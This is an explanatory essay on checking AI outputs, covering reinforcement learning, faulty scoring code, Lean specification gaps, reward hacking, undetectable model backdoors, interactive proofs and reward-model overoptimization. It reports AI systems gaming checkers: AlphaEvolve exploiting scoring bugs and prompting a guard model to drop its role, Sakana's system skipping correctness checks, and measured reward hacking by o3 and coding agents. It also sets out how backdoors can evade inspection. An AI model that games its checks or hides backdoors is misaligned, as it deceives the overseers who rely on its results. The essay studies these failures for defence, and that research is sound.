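Training helped on all three sets when the user drew only a few samples. On CodeContests, one sample after training did about as well as four before it, but the untrained model did better with 256 samples or more. It solved 22 problems that the trained model never solved, while the trained model solved 12 that the untrained one never did. One of the 22 was to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list. The untrained model got this right in 375 of its 1,024 programs, but every program from the trained model ran out of time. Cheng and colleagues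 suggest that training shifts a model towards some methods and away from others, which can make a rare but necessary method more common or eliminate it.

Other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models and counted a problem as new if the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. New problems, minus those lost in the same way, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four physics and mathematics problem sets. Two studies of programming tasks found larger gains. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), the advantage from reinforcement learning on contest problems persisted at 256 samples. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning,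 it solved 88.2% of the problems with eight samples, while its starting model solved 85.7% with 256. Ten of the problems were not solved by either version.

The results probably differ because the starting models had different room to improve. Cheng and colleagues found that large increases in coverage generally came where it had been low. But training can't begin if coverage is too low. In a small experiment by Yang, rewards raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had produced a right answer to it. If every attempt fails and gets the same score, training doesn't favour one over another. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail checker therefore also needs a first success, which takes 1/p attempts on average if each attempt succeeds with probability p.

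### Partial credit

A checker that gives partial credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the user has to find a secret 20-bit string. If the checker returns only "right" or "wrong", the user can do no better than try the 1,048,576 possibilities one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average.

Now suppose the checker reports how many bits are right. The user submits any string, then changes one bit at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. The string is right after at most 21 attempts. If the user instead flips bits at random and undoes every flip that lowers the score, correcting a string with ten wrong bits takes about 59 further attempts on average. FunSearch's scores guided its search in the same way.

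Juba and Vempala give a similar theoretical example. The user has to turn each incoming string of n bits into another by an unknown linear rule, in which each output bit records whether the sum of certain input bits is odd or even. If the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", any user makes at least (2ⁿ − 1)/2 errors in the worst case. If the test also identifies one wrong bit after each failure, the user can keep the total to n² errors. For n = 20, the number falls from over 524,000 to 400.

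Partial credit can also go to useless programs. During training, Cheng and colleagues rewarded each program for the fraction of ten tests it passed. If the right answer to half of the tests is "no", a program that always prints "no" gets half credit.

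## How can an output pass the checker and still fail the user?

A program that always prints "no" may get only half credit, but other useless outputs get full marks. The checker's code may contain a mistake that makes it accept them. It may correctly check a different problem from the one the user had in mind. Or it may check the right problem but not test for something else the user needs, such as security.

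### Mistakes in the scoring code

Georgiev and colleagues ran into a scoring mistake on the first problem they gave to AlphaEvolve. The problem asks how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. A function's score is its smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of its total size. Mathematicians had already proved that this score can't exceed 0.411, yet the search always ended with functions that scored above that limit.

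The problem came from how the code calculated areas. A computer often estimates the area under a curve from its height at a finite number of points. If the curve has narrow spikes at exactly those points, the estimate is large even though the true area is close to zero. The researchers had let the system propose any function, and it eventually proposed a highly irregular one for which the estimate happened to be wrong. They say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, because a computer can calculate their areas exactly.

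They repaired other scores in different ways:

- **Exact arithmetic.** One score depended on where a function last changes sign, which rounding errors can obscure. The team wrote a fast checker with ordinary rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions.
- **A penalty for degenerate answers.** Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A search for a counterexample can make distances almost equal by crowding corners together. The team therefore divided each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that halving that side makes the same error count four times as much.
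- **A deliberately low score.** The moving sofa problem asks for the largest object that fits round the corner of a corridor. In a three-dimensional version, the code counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. AlphaEvolve's best object has a volume of about 1.84 by estimate and at least 1.81 by this strict count. The two earlier designs had about 1.74 and 1.77, so the new one is larger even on the strict count.

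Repairing a checker can also exclude good answers. For a problem about points and lines, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, so that the code could decide exactly whether a point lies on a line. In the theory's terms, this made the test safer but less viable, because the search can no longer find arrangements that don't fit on such a grid.

In one case, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by writing a program that questions three guards, some of whom lie, and then opens one of three doors. Cheap language models played the guards. The search soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models made mistakes on the convoluted questions. After many rewordings, the search found a question that told the guard to drop its role and tell the truth. The program then earned the full $110 but no longer solved the puzzle.

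The start-up Sakana AI ran into a similar fault in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer combined a language model with evolutionary search to rewrite AI programs for graphics processors, and Sakana claimed that the rewritten programs ran 10 to 100 times faster. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code and had, in a number of cases, avoided the check for correctness.

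Georgiev and colleagues could tell at once that something was wrong, because a theorem limited how high the true score could be. Sakana had no such limit to check against, and a hundredfold speedup is suspicious but not impossible. No one noticed the mistake until outsiders ran the code themselves.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant such as Lean makes far fewer mistakes of this kind, but it checks only the statement it receives, and a small slip in writing that statement can change its meaning. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, n − 1 is always less than n. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the formula is false when n is 0. If a conjecture contains a slip like this, a system may "disprove" it in one line.

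Mistakes can also enter before anyone writes any Lean. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved problem 124 from a website of Erdős's open problems. The problem concerns which whole numbers are sums of powers of a few fixed bases. Lean accepted the proof, and the formal statement matched a question Erdős had asked.

But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion that Anh Nguyễn started that month, that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which comes from two fairly obscure 1997 problem collections. The harder version is in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and the proof appears to have no bearing on it. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao noted that Erdős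 had left a key hypothesis out of the 1997 version, so that version follows from a known result called Brown's criterion.

Brown's criterion concerns an increasing list of whole numbers that starts with 1. If no number is more than 1 above the sum of all the earlier ones, then every positive whole number is a sum of different numbers from the list. The powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) just satisfy this condition. Bloom considered the solved problem to be at the level of a mathematics competition. It had been open for almost thirty years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously and suggested that Erdős may have miswritten the harder question.

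Aristotle's result is correct, and nobody had noticed the easy argument before. It fails only a user who wanted the harder version solved and took "problem 124" to mean that version. Such gaps are not rare. By Kevin Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 13% of OpenAI's October 2026 papers did not state the main theorem.

A mistranslated statement does little harm in training, as AlphaProof's millions of rough translations showed. It becomes a problem when someone announces its proof as a proof of the original conjecture.

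### What the specification leaves out

Even a correct specification covers only some of what its user wants. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, together with proofs in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

On its own, this theorem would also hold for a library that leaves every file unchanged. lean-zip guarantees more than that because its other proofs cover the compression format. But the theorem applies only to files that the library itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover arbitrary files sent by an attacker.

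The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author had the AI model Claude attack the library for a weekend. The author first removed the proofs and documentation, in case Claude gave up on code that supposedly had no bugs. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a very good result for a program of this type. They did reveal two faults outside it:

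- The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs at all. It reserved memory according to the size given in the archive's header, without comparing this with the actual file, so a tiny archive with a false size could crash the program.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need in order to run, could miscalculate the size of a block of memory. An enormous request wrapped round to a small number, and the program then wrote past the end of the block. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

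Someone could have spotted from a list of the library's parts that the archive reader lacked proofs. The runtime flaw is harder to guard against, because every proof about a Lean program assumes the runtime works correctly. The post compares lean-zip to CompCert, a compiler with formal proofs. A 2011 study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but found some in the part that had no proofs.

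Program search has the same weakness when the score omits part of what the user asked for. Georgiev and colleagues tried a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one empty square in each row and column. Their prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but they scored programs only on perfect squares such as 36 and 49. AlphaEvolve found a program that was optimal for all perfect squares and erratic for other values of n. The prompt's request for a general method had no effect on which programs survived.

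### Why the best score is usually too high

Picking the highest-scoring output from a large number of candidates can select one that passes the checker but fails the user, even if a machine generated the candidates at random, with no intent to cheat.

A checker whose errors average out to zero across all candidates still tends to overrate the highest scorer, because candidates with errors in their favor are more likely to win. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest scorer of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6 points above average, but its quality is only about 2.3 points above average, and the rest is error. With a million candidates, the winner's score is about 6.9 points above average and its quality about 3.4.

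In this example, more searching still helps because it improves the quality of the winner. A loophole in the checker is worse because the scoring error it causes is rare but huge. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 hits a bug that gives it a higher score than any real solution could get. The chance that such a candidate turns up and wins is about 1% in a search of 1,000 candidates, but it is almost certain to happen in a search of a million.

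Drawing more samples doesn't change the share of passing programs that are correct, so it doesn't matter to a system that picks among them at random. But if the system picks the highest-scoring program, a larger search makes it more likely that the program scores well without being correct.

Evolutionary systems strengthen this effect. They store the fake in the database and show it to the model as an example to improve on, so one accidental fake can dominate the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up code, calls this a central failure of such systems. The quickly computed score available to the system rises, while performance on more realistic tasks stays the same or gets worse.

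### Training against a faulty checker

Selecting outputs with the checker leaves the model unchanged, so each new search has to find the loophole again by chance. If developers also train the model on the checker's verdicts, the model learns to exploit the loophole routinely, which researchers call reward hacking.

In a standard idealised picture of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of every answer that gets full marks on a problem by the same factor, so honest answers and answers that exploit a loophole keep their original proportions. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and exploits a loophole once in 1,000. After training, about 91% of its passing answers use the loophole. If the model solves an easier problem honestly 30% of the time and exploits a loophole at the same rate as before, only about 0.3% of its passing answers use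 the loophole. Hard problems are therefore the most likely to teach a model to exploit the checker, and developers need them most because the model has the most to learn from them.

Several groups have measured how often finished models do this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Gabor and Lynch (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested three commercial coding agents and saw explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and less clear misbehaviour by Google's Gemini CLI. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), exploits in 2026 took more steps and were more complex. In one study it quotes, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning in 72% of episodes. The models often seemed to treat the exploit as a legitimate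 way to solve the problem, so even here "cheating" may be the wrong word for some of these cases.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures this problem on larger programs. The agents get a description of the program and visible tests that each cover one feature. The researchers withhold other tests that combine these features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was larger for smaller models, and it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the code.

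*SpecBench* treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but that is debatable, because features that work separately can also fail together through ordinary engineering faults. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. It instead examines the code, and counts a solution as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that happen to pass. It then divides that count by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. If it divided by all attempts, a model too weak to pass any visible tests would appear perfectly honest.

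The size of the gap matters more than its cause to the user of a long program, but the cause matters a great deal to the model's developer. Better training data might fix an engineering fault, while more training on the same tests would make reward hacking worse. These rates don't show how much of the behaviour came from training, because they describe finished models rather than the same model before and after training.

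### Does a checker have to withstand every possible output?

Developers usually test a checker on answers from people or from an earlier model. If it accepts all the correct ones, that is some evidence of its viability but not of its safety. To test its safety, they also need to try wrong answers, and the kind of wrong answer matters.

Suppose a test suite rejects all of 10,000 faulty programs written by human programmers. We can then be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.03% of faulty programs of that kind. That still allows about 300 false accepts among a million faulty candidates. A search also produces other kinds of fault, because it selects for whatever the suite misses.

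A test must withstand hostile helpers if the class of helpful ones is rich enough. Goldreich and colleagues give a simpler version of this theorem for one-shot goals. If a user succeeds with every helpful helper, then the user's rule for when to stop is a safe test against any helper, including a malicious one. A developer who wants a checker to work with any model therefore needs one that catches deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes.

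The proof uses a helper that serves people who send one kind of message well and misleads everyone else. A program with the visible test answers written into it has much the same structure, because it gives the right output for the tested inputs and an arbitrary output for the rest. *Countdown-Code* counts programs of exactly this type, so the example doesn't depend on imagining a malicious model.

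The theorem assumes a rich class, which is reasonable for a public contest that accepts entries from any source, or for a company that plans to replace its model every few months. The assumption doesn't hold for one familiar model that writes a few answers a day to routine questions, and a weaker checker may be good enough there.

Training falls in between these cases. The developer starts with one known model, but every round of training changes it, and the change tends to be towards answers that the checker overrates. Evidence about the checker from before training is therefore out of date. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because training produces one sequence of models and not every possible helper. I would still treat the checker as if the theorem applied, since nobody can predict which helpers the sequence will include.

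### Which defences help?

The most common defence is a second, stricter check that the search never uses. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses one to study the problem. It trains four open models on 1,461 contest problems with rewards from an evaluator that has known leaks, and uses a strict evaluator only for auditing. If, for example, 60% of programs pass the leaky evaluator and 45% pass the strict one, the 15-point difference is false success.

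Once a developer uses a hidden check to choose between candidates, it is no longer hidden from the search, which will also start to favour outputs that this check wrongly passes. The hidden check may also have the same gaps as the visible tests, particularly if the same person wrote both. Gabor and Lynch found that held-out tests did very little to improve the detection of reward hacking, whereas a language model that read the code did well in clear cases. It is a separate question how far anyone can trust a learned checker like this.

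Independent checkers protect against mistakes in the checking code. Outsiders exposed Sakana's error with their own measurements, and several independently written checkers accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. It helps if the checkers have little in common. A proof checker written in Rust, for instance, avoids the flaw found in Lean's runtime because it doesn't depend on that runtime. But all sound checkers will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

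Only people who know what the user wants can catch a wrong statement. The research institute Epoch AI includes such a human check in its test of AI models on 68 conjectures of Erdős. Fifty of the formal statements come from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. A program translated the rest into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem. A model succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation and a separate program, Comparator, accepts the proof.

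Epoch AI chose formal proofs because other checks had proved unreliable. Only a minority of open problems ask for an object, such as a graph, that a program can test directly, and Epoch AI found that even these tests accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

Reviewing a specification is much less work than reviewing 17 million lines of proof, but it takes a different skill. A reviewer can compare each written condition with the original text more easily than notice a missing one. If the original has the same omission, as Erdős's later version of problem 124 did, a perfect translation will preserve it. Software reviewers also face an open-ended list of things a program should *not* do.

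A surprisingly easy success can be a warning. When the news about problem 124 broke, Buzzard first responded that someone who knew the problem should confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Buzzard also wanted to know whether the literature already contained a solution, and remarked on how short the proof was.

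## What can be done when there is no checker?

Much of what people want from a helper has no exact statement, or has one that nobody can test in time. Erdős's problem 124 did have an exact statement, which people could compare with the original question.

### Why a checker may be missing

Waiting to see what happens would be a sound test of some proposals, but the answer comes too late. A design for a nuclear waste store is good if nothing leaks for thousands of years, and a drug's rare side effects may appear only after many patients have taken it. The theory also relies on trial and error, and assumes that a wrong attempt does no permanent harm.

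For other goals, nobody knows how to write the test. People often recognise a good explanation when they read one, but they can't write down a rule that picks out the good ones. They may disagree about whether a policy was wise even after seeing its effects.

A user may also want something to be absent, such as hidden flaws in a program. One example proves that a flaw exists, but no number of clean test runs proves that there are none.

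Goldreich and colleagues sort goals by what the referee's verdict depends on. Some goals are intellectual, such as factoring a number. Others are control-oriented, such as printing a page, and only the helper's actions matter. For information-gathering goals, the verdict depends on something the helper can observe and the user can't, as when a user consults a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. The list isn't complete, but it helps show what a checker would need where none exists.

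More computing power could be enough to check an answer only when the goal is intellectual. To check a print job, the user has to see the page. In the morning, the user cannot check a rain forecast by computing more, and has to find a second source or wait to see whether it rains. Over a hundred days, the user can test the forecaster well by comparing each forecast with the weather. Someone who asks once whether to evacuate a town below a volcano has no such record to learn from.

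### Proving that a model has no backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how hard it can be to check that something is absent. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

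Their first construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that reads certain digits of each application as a signature. The component reverses the classifier's decision if the signature is valid and otherwise does nothing. The bank would have to forge a signature to notice any difference by submitting applications. If a random application has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature, testing a billion applications a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one.

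An engineer who could read the model's code might still notice the extra component. The second construction stays hidden even if the bank inspects every number in the model, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to a training method that first draws random numbers to define features of the input, then learns how much weight to give each feature. The company runs this method faithfully on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. They still look random but contain a hidden direction, and shifting an application slightly in that direction reverses the decision.

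The proof depends on an assumption from cryptography. Finding the hidden direction would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. A similar construction for another simple type of neural network relies on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network of points.

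The lattice assumption became slightly less certain in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who also worked on the backdoor result, said the algorithm matters only if there are quantum computers larger than the Earth, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack applies to lattices with extra structure, while the backdoor proof relies on unstructured ones. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that three companion papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

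Any efficient test that passes honestly trained models must pass the backdoored ones almost equally often, since otherwise it would tell them apart, which the result rules out. In the theory's terms, a viable test therefore can't be safe unless it takes an impractical amount of computing.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that earlier backdoors that survive full inspection work only in networks with one hidden layer, and that the lattice-based one gives its owner less power than an outsider can get without the key. Their own construction gives the owner far more power and works in deeper networks, provided that the first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and that the later layers neither stretch nor squeeze differences too much. Even unlimited computing power then can't reliably distinguish the honest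 and backdoored models, because they are statistically so similar. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

The evidence for language models is even more theoretical. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines obfuscation, which hides how a program works, with steganography, which hides messages in ordinary text. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscation far from practical. None of these papers shows that a model in use today has a backdoor.

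A bank that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each application before the model sees it, which can drown out a small secret change. But the bank has to know roughly how large the change might be, and a company that knows about the noise can plan for it. The bank could instead supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. That works if the bank is buying computing power, but a bank that is buying expertise doesn't know which procedure to ask for. Training the model a little more afterward is less promising, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

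### Random tests for exact claims

When a claim is exact but slow to check directly, a few random questions can sometimes settle it. Rūsiņš Freivalds found an example in the 1970s. A helper claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Computing the product by the school method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds's test picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C = AB, then A(Br) and Cr are always equal.

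Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the helper writes 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

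One trial exposes this mistake half the time, and any other mistake at least half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. With the rest of r fixed, changing its kth number from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dr, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

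If the user draws a new r for each trial, a wrong product passes all 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 trials take at most six billion multiplications, while the school method takes a trillion. If the user draws r from a larger set of numbers, even one trial can catch a wrong product with near certainty. *Maverick* (2026) discusses using the test to check language-model computations that a user runs on someone else's machines. The test shows that the machine did the model's arithmetic correctly, but the model's answer may still be wrong.

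The saving comes from the randomness. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) proves that, without random choices, checking a product takes roughly as much arithmetic as computing it. That amount grows about as fast as n^2.25, according to an OpenAI model's result described in NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*. The arithmetic in one of Freivalds's trials grows as n².

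This test is safe against any helper, even a hostile one, as long as the helper commits to C before the user draws r. A helper that knew r could choose a wrong C that still gives the right Cr. Unlike a program checker that queries the helper again, the test works even if the user can't reset the helper.

Mathematicians already use Freivalds' test to check calculations that most readers couldn't repeat. *Explicit $H_3$ relation in the diagrammatic Hecke category* (2026) comes with an exact verification program and a quick version, based on the test, for people with ordinary computers. But each test of this kind relies on special structure in its problem, and a user with a new problem may not find any.

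### Questioning a stronger party

An interactive proof can also establish a claim for which nobody knows a short certificate. Suppose a user has two networks of points and links, and wants to know whether they are the same network with the points renamed. If they are, the helper can prove it by supplying the renaming. If they aren't, there may be no comparably short proof. With 30 points, the user would have to rule out about 2.7 × 10³² possible renamings. Faster methods exist, such as the one in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026), but their running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

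The user can test the helper's claim that the networks differ in this way:

1. The user secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, renames its points at random, and sends the result to the helper.
2. The helper answers which of the two networks it came from.
3. The user compares the answer with the coin.

A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six links, with two links at every point. The user tosses a coin to choose one of these networks, renames its points at random, and asks the helper which it was. A capable helper can always tell, however the points are renamed. If the two networks were the same except for the names of their points, the renamed copy would not reveal which one the user had chosen, and even an all-powerful helper would be right only half the time. The probability of twenty correct answers in a row would then be about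 one in a million.

The user becomes convinced that no renaming exists but doesn't learn why. Unlike a Lean proof, the conversation is hard to use to convince anyone else, because someone who reads the transcript can't tell whether the user kept the coin tosses secret.

The interactive proofs behind Juba and Sudan's result on PSPACE rely on a more general idea that also appears in a simpler method, the sum-check protocol, which lets a user check the total of an enormous sum. A tiny example is the sum of g(x, y) = xy + x over all x and y equal to 0 or 1. The true total is 3, but a dishonest helper claims 5.

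1. The user asks for the total as a function of x alone, with both values of y already added up. The true function is 3x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so a helper that claimed 5 has to send something else, perhaps 3x + 1.
2. The user picks a random number for x, say 7. The helper's function gives 22, and the helper must now defend that value. The correct value is 21.
3. The user asks for g(7, y) as a function of y. The truth is 7y + 7, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 21. The helper sends 8y + 7 instead.
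4. The user picks 4 for y. The helper's function gives 39. The user works out g(7, 4) = 35 directly, and the lie is exposed.

Each false answer forces the helper to give another, unless the user's random number is a point where the false function and the true one agree. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, and more complicated polynomials at only a few, so a user who picks from a large range of numbers will rarely pick such a point. With 100 variables, the full sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the user needs only 100 rounds and one direct calculation.

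These methods are safe against any helper, but the claim must have an exact meaning and the user must be able to carry out the final step. They cannot test whether a proposed pension reform is wise, because that claim has no exact meaning. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies its criteria to both matrix products and the review of a schedule. For matrix products, algebra guarantees that a false claim passes a round at most half the time. If the questions and answers are in ordinary language, someone has to estimate that rate from experience, and the estimate may not hold for a different helper.

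### Letting the world decide

For a goal that involves the physical world, the user can run an experiment. Google researchers did this with aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a particular protein (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*). AI agents designed about 1,000 strands per round. The laboratory made them all, mixed them with magnetic beads that carried the protein, and sequenced the ones that stuck. The agents used the results to design the next round. Each round took about ten days and cost up to $3 per candidate for the DNA and chemicals. The table gives the newly designed strands that bound to their target.

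| Protein | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |
| Myoglobin | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

Computer predictions could not have replaced the laboratory tests. The researchers tried twelve existing scores on the last myoglobin round, and ten of them separated binders from non-binders about as well as guessing, or worse. The two useful scores measure how well a strand folds on its own, without the protein.

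The second myoglobin round shows that an experiment can have a loophole too. The agents had focused on a folded shape that seemed to bind well. The round succeeded by the crudest measure, as the share of strands whose concentration the beads at least doubled rose from 6.5% to 12.4%. But the laboratory had also tested the strands on bare beads and other proteins, and 72 of the 89 binders in that comparison also stuck to other proteins. The agents worked out from the data that the shape was sticky in general, and moved most of the third round to other shapes.

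The improvement over the three rounds doesn't measure learning alone, because the researchers also replaced the agents' software after the first round. A hit is also a modest success. In separate measurements on thrombin, the entirely new designs bound only weakly, and the strong binders were improved versions of sequences from the literature.

Apart from chance errors, an experiment reliably tests the property it measures, whatever helper proposed the design, because the result doesn't depend on anything the helper says about it. Other properties remain untested, and a strand that sticks to thrombin in a tube is a long way from being a safe medicine. Experiments are also slower than programs. At this laboratory's pace, testing the million samples of a FunSearch run would take about 27 years and cost up to $3 million. The approach also works only when failures are harmless, as they are when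 a strand doesn't stick.

### Models that judge other models

The remaining option is to evaluate answers with another model. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use it to pick the best of n answers or to score answers in reinforcement learning. It can evaluate a summary or an explanation, for which no exact checker exists, but it has learned from a limited set of comparisons.

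Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search pushes such a score too far. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with the small models, and scored those answers with the large one. As the search pushed harder, the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

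For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here, d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, R is about 0.83 with 10 samples, peaks at 1 with about 150, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

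Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain a fall in the winner's quality, because they only slow its improvement. The reward model must have been wrong in particular ways that the search could find just by picking the top score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later research found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

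One remedy is to combine many judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* presents Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and judging models. In the tests, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four collections covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the final answer was chosen | Correct on average |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
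| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

A plain average did badly because it gives inaccurate judges as much weight as accurate ones. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, its approval triples the odds that an answer is right. If it accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, its approval raises the odds by only a fifth. Weaver estimates these rates mainly from how often the judges agree with one another, and needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.

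The estimate assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent among right answers and among wrong answers. Iyengar's judges did not meet that condition. The Weaver paper also found that each extra judge added less, and attributes this to biases the judges share on hard questions. Weaver had trouble finding the few right answers to a set of very hard contest problems.

Learned checkers are therefore safe only against helpers and questions like those in their tests. The researchers could calculate Weaver's figures because they used questions with known answers. When the question is whether a policy is wise, there is no answer key to show how often the judges are wrong. A learned checker can also have a backdoor. The bank's loan classifier is a learned checker, and a user who gets one from an untrusted company has the same problem as the bank.

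### Are more goals becoming checkable?

Optimists can point to goals that had no practical checker a few years ago but have one now. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries replaced an open-ended search for crashes with exact theorems. Testing a newly designed protein usually takes three to six weeks per round, while the aptamer laboratory tested a thousand candidates in ten days. Learned checkers are also starting to need less computing. A small model trained to imitate Weaver kept about 98% of its accuracy while using up to 99.97% less computing. Much of this work can also be reused. Once experts agree on a definition, such as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, every later attempt can use it.

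Sceptics reply that candidates are multiplying faster than ways to judge them. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) observes that researchers treat generating plausible scientific hypotheses as largely solved, while deciding which ones are correct remains harder and less standardised. The goal that becomes checkable is also often narrower than the original one, such as a decoder that doesn't crash instead of one that shows the right picture. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no quick inspection can find every backdoor.

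Both sides are right, but about different goals. The optimists' examples all have an exact property to prove or a result that soon becomes visible, and progress on such problems should continue. That progress helps much less with questions of wisdom or with harm that takes decades to appear. For these, users still have to rely on human or AI judges whose error rates nobody can measure.

The aptamer project shows how much difference a real test can make. Its first designs came from Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which models debate and rank one another's ideas. None of the system's 167 new thrombin designs worked. Only an experiment revealed that the standard end pieces required by the laboratory procedure had stuck to the designed part of the strands.
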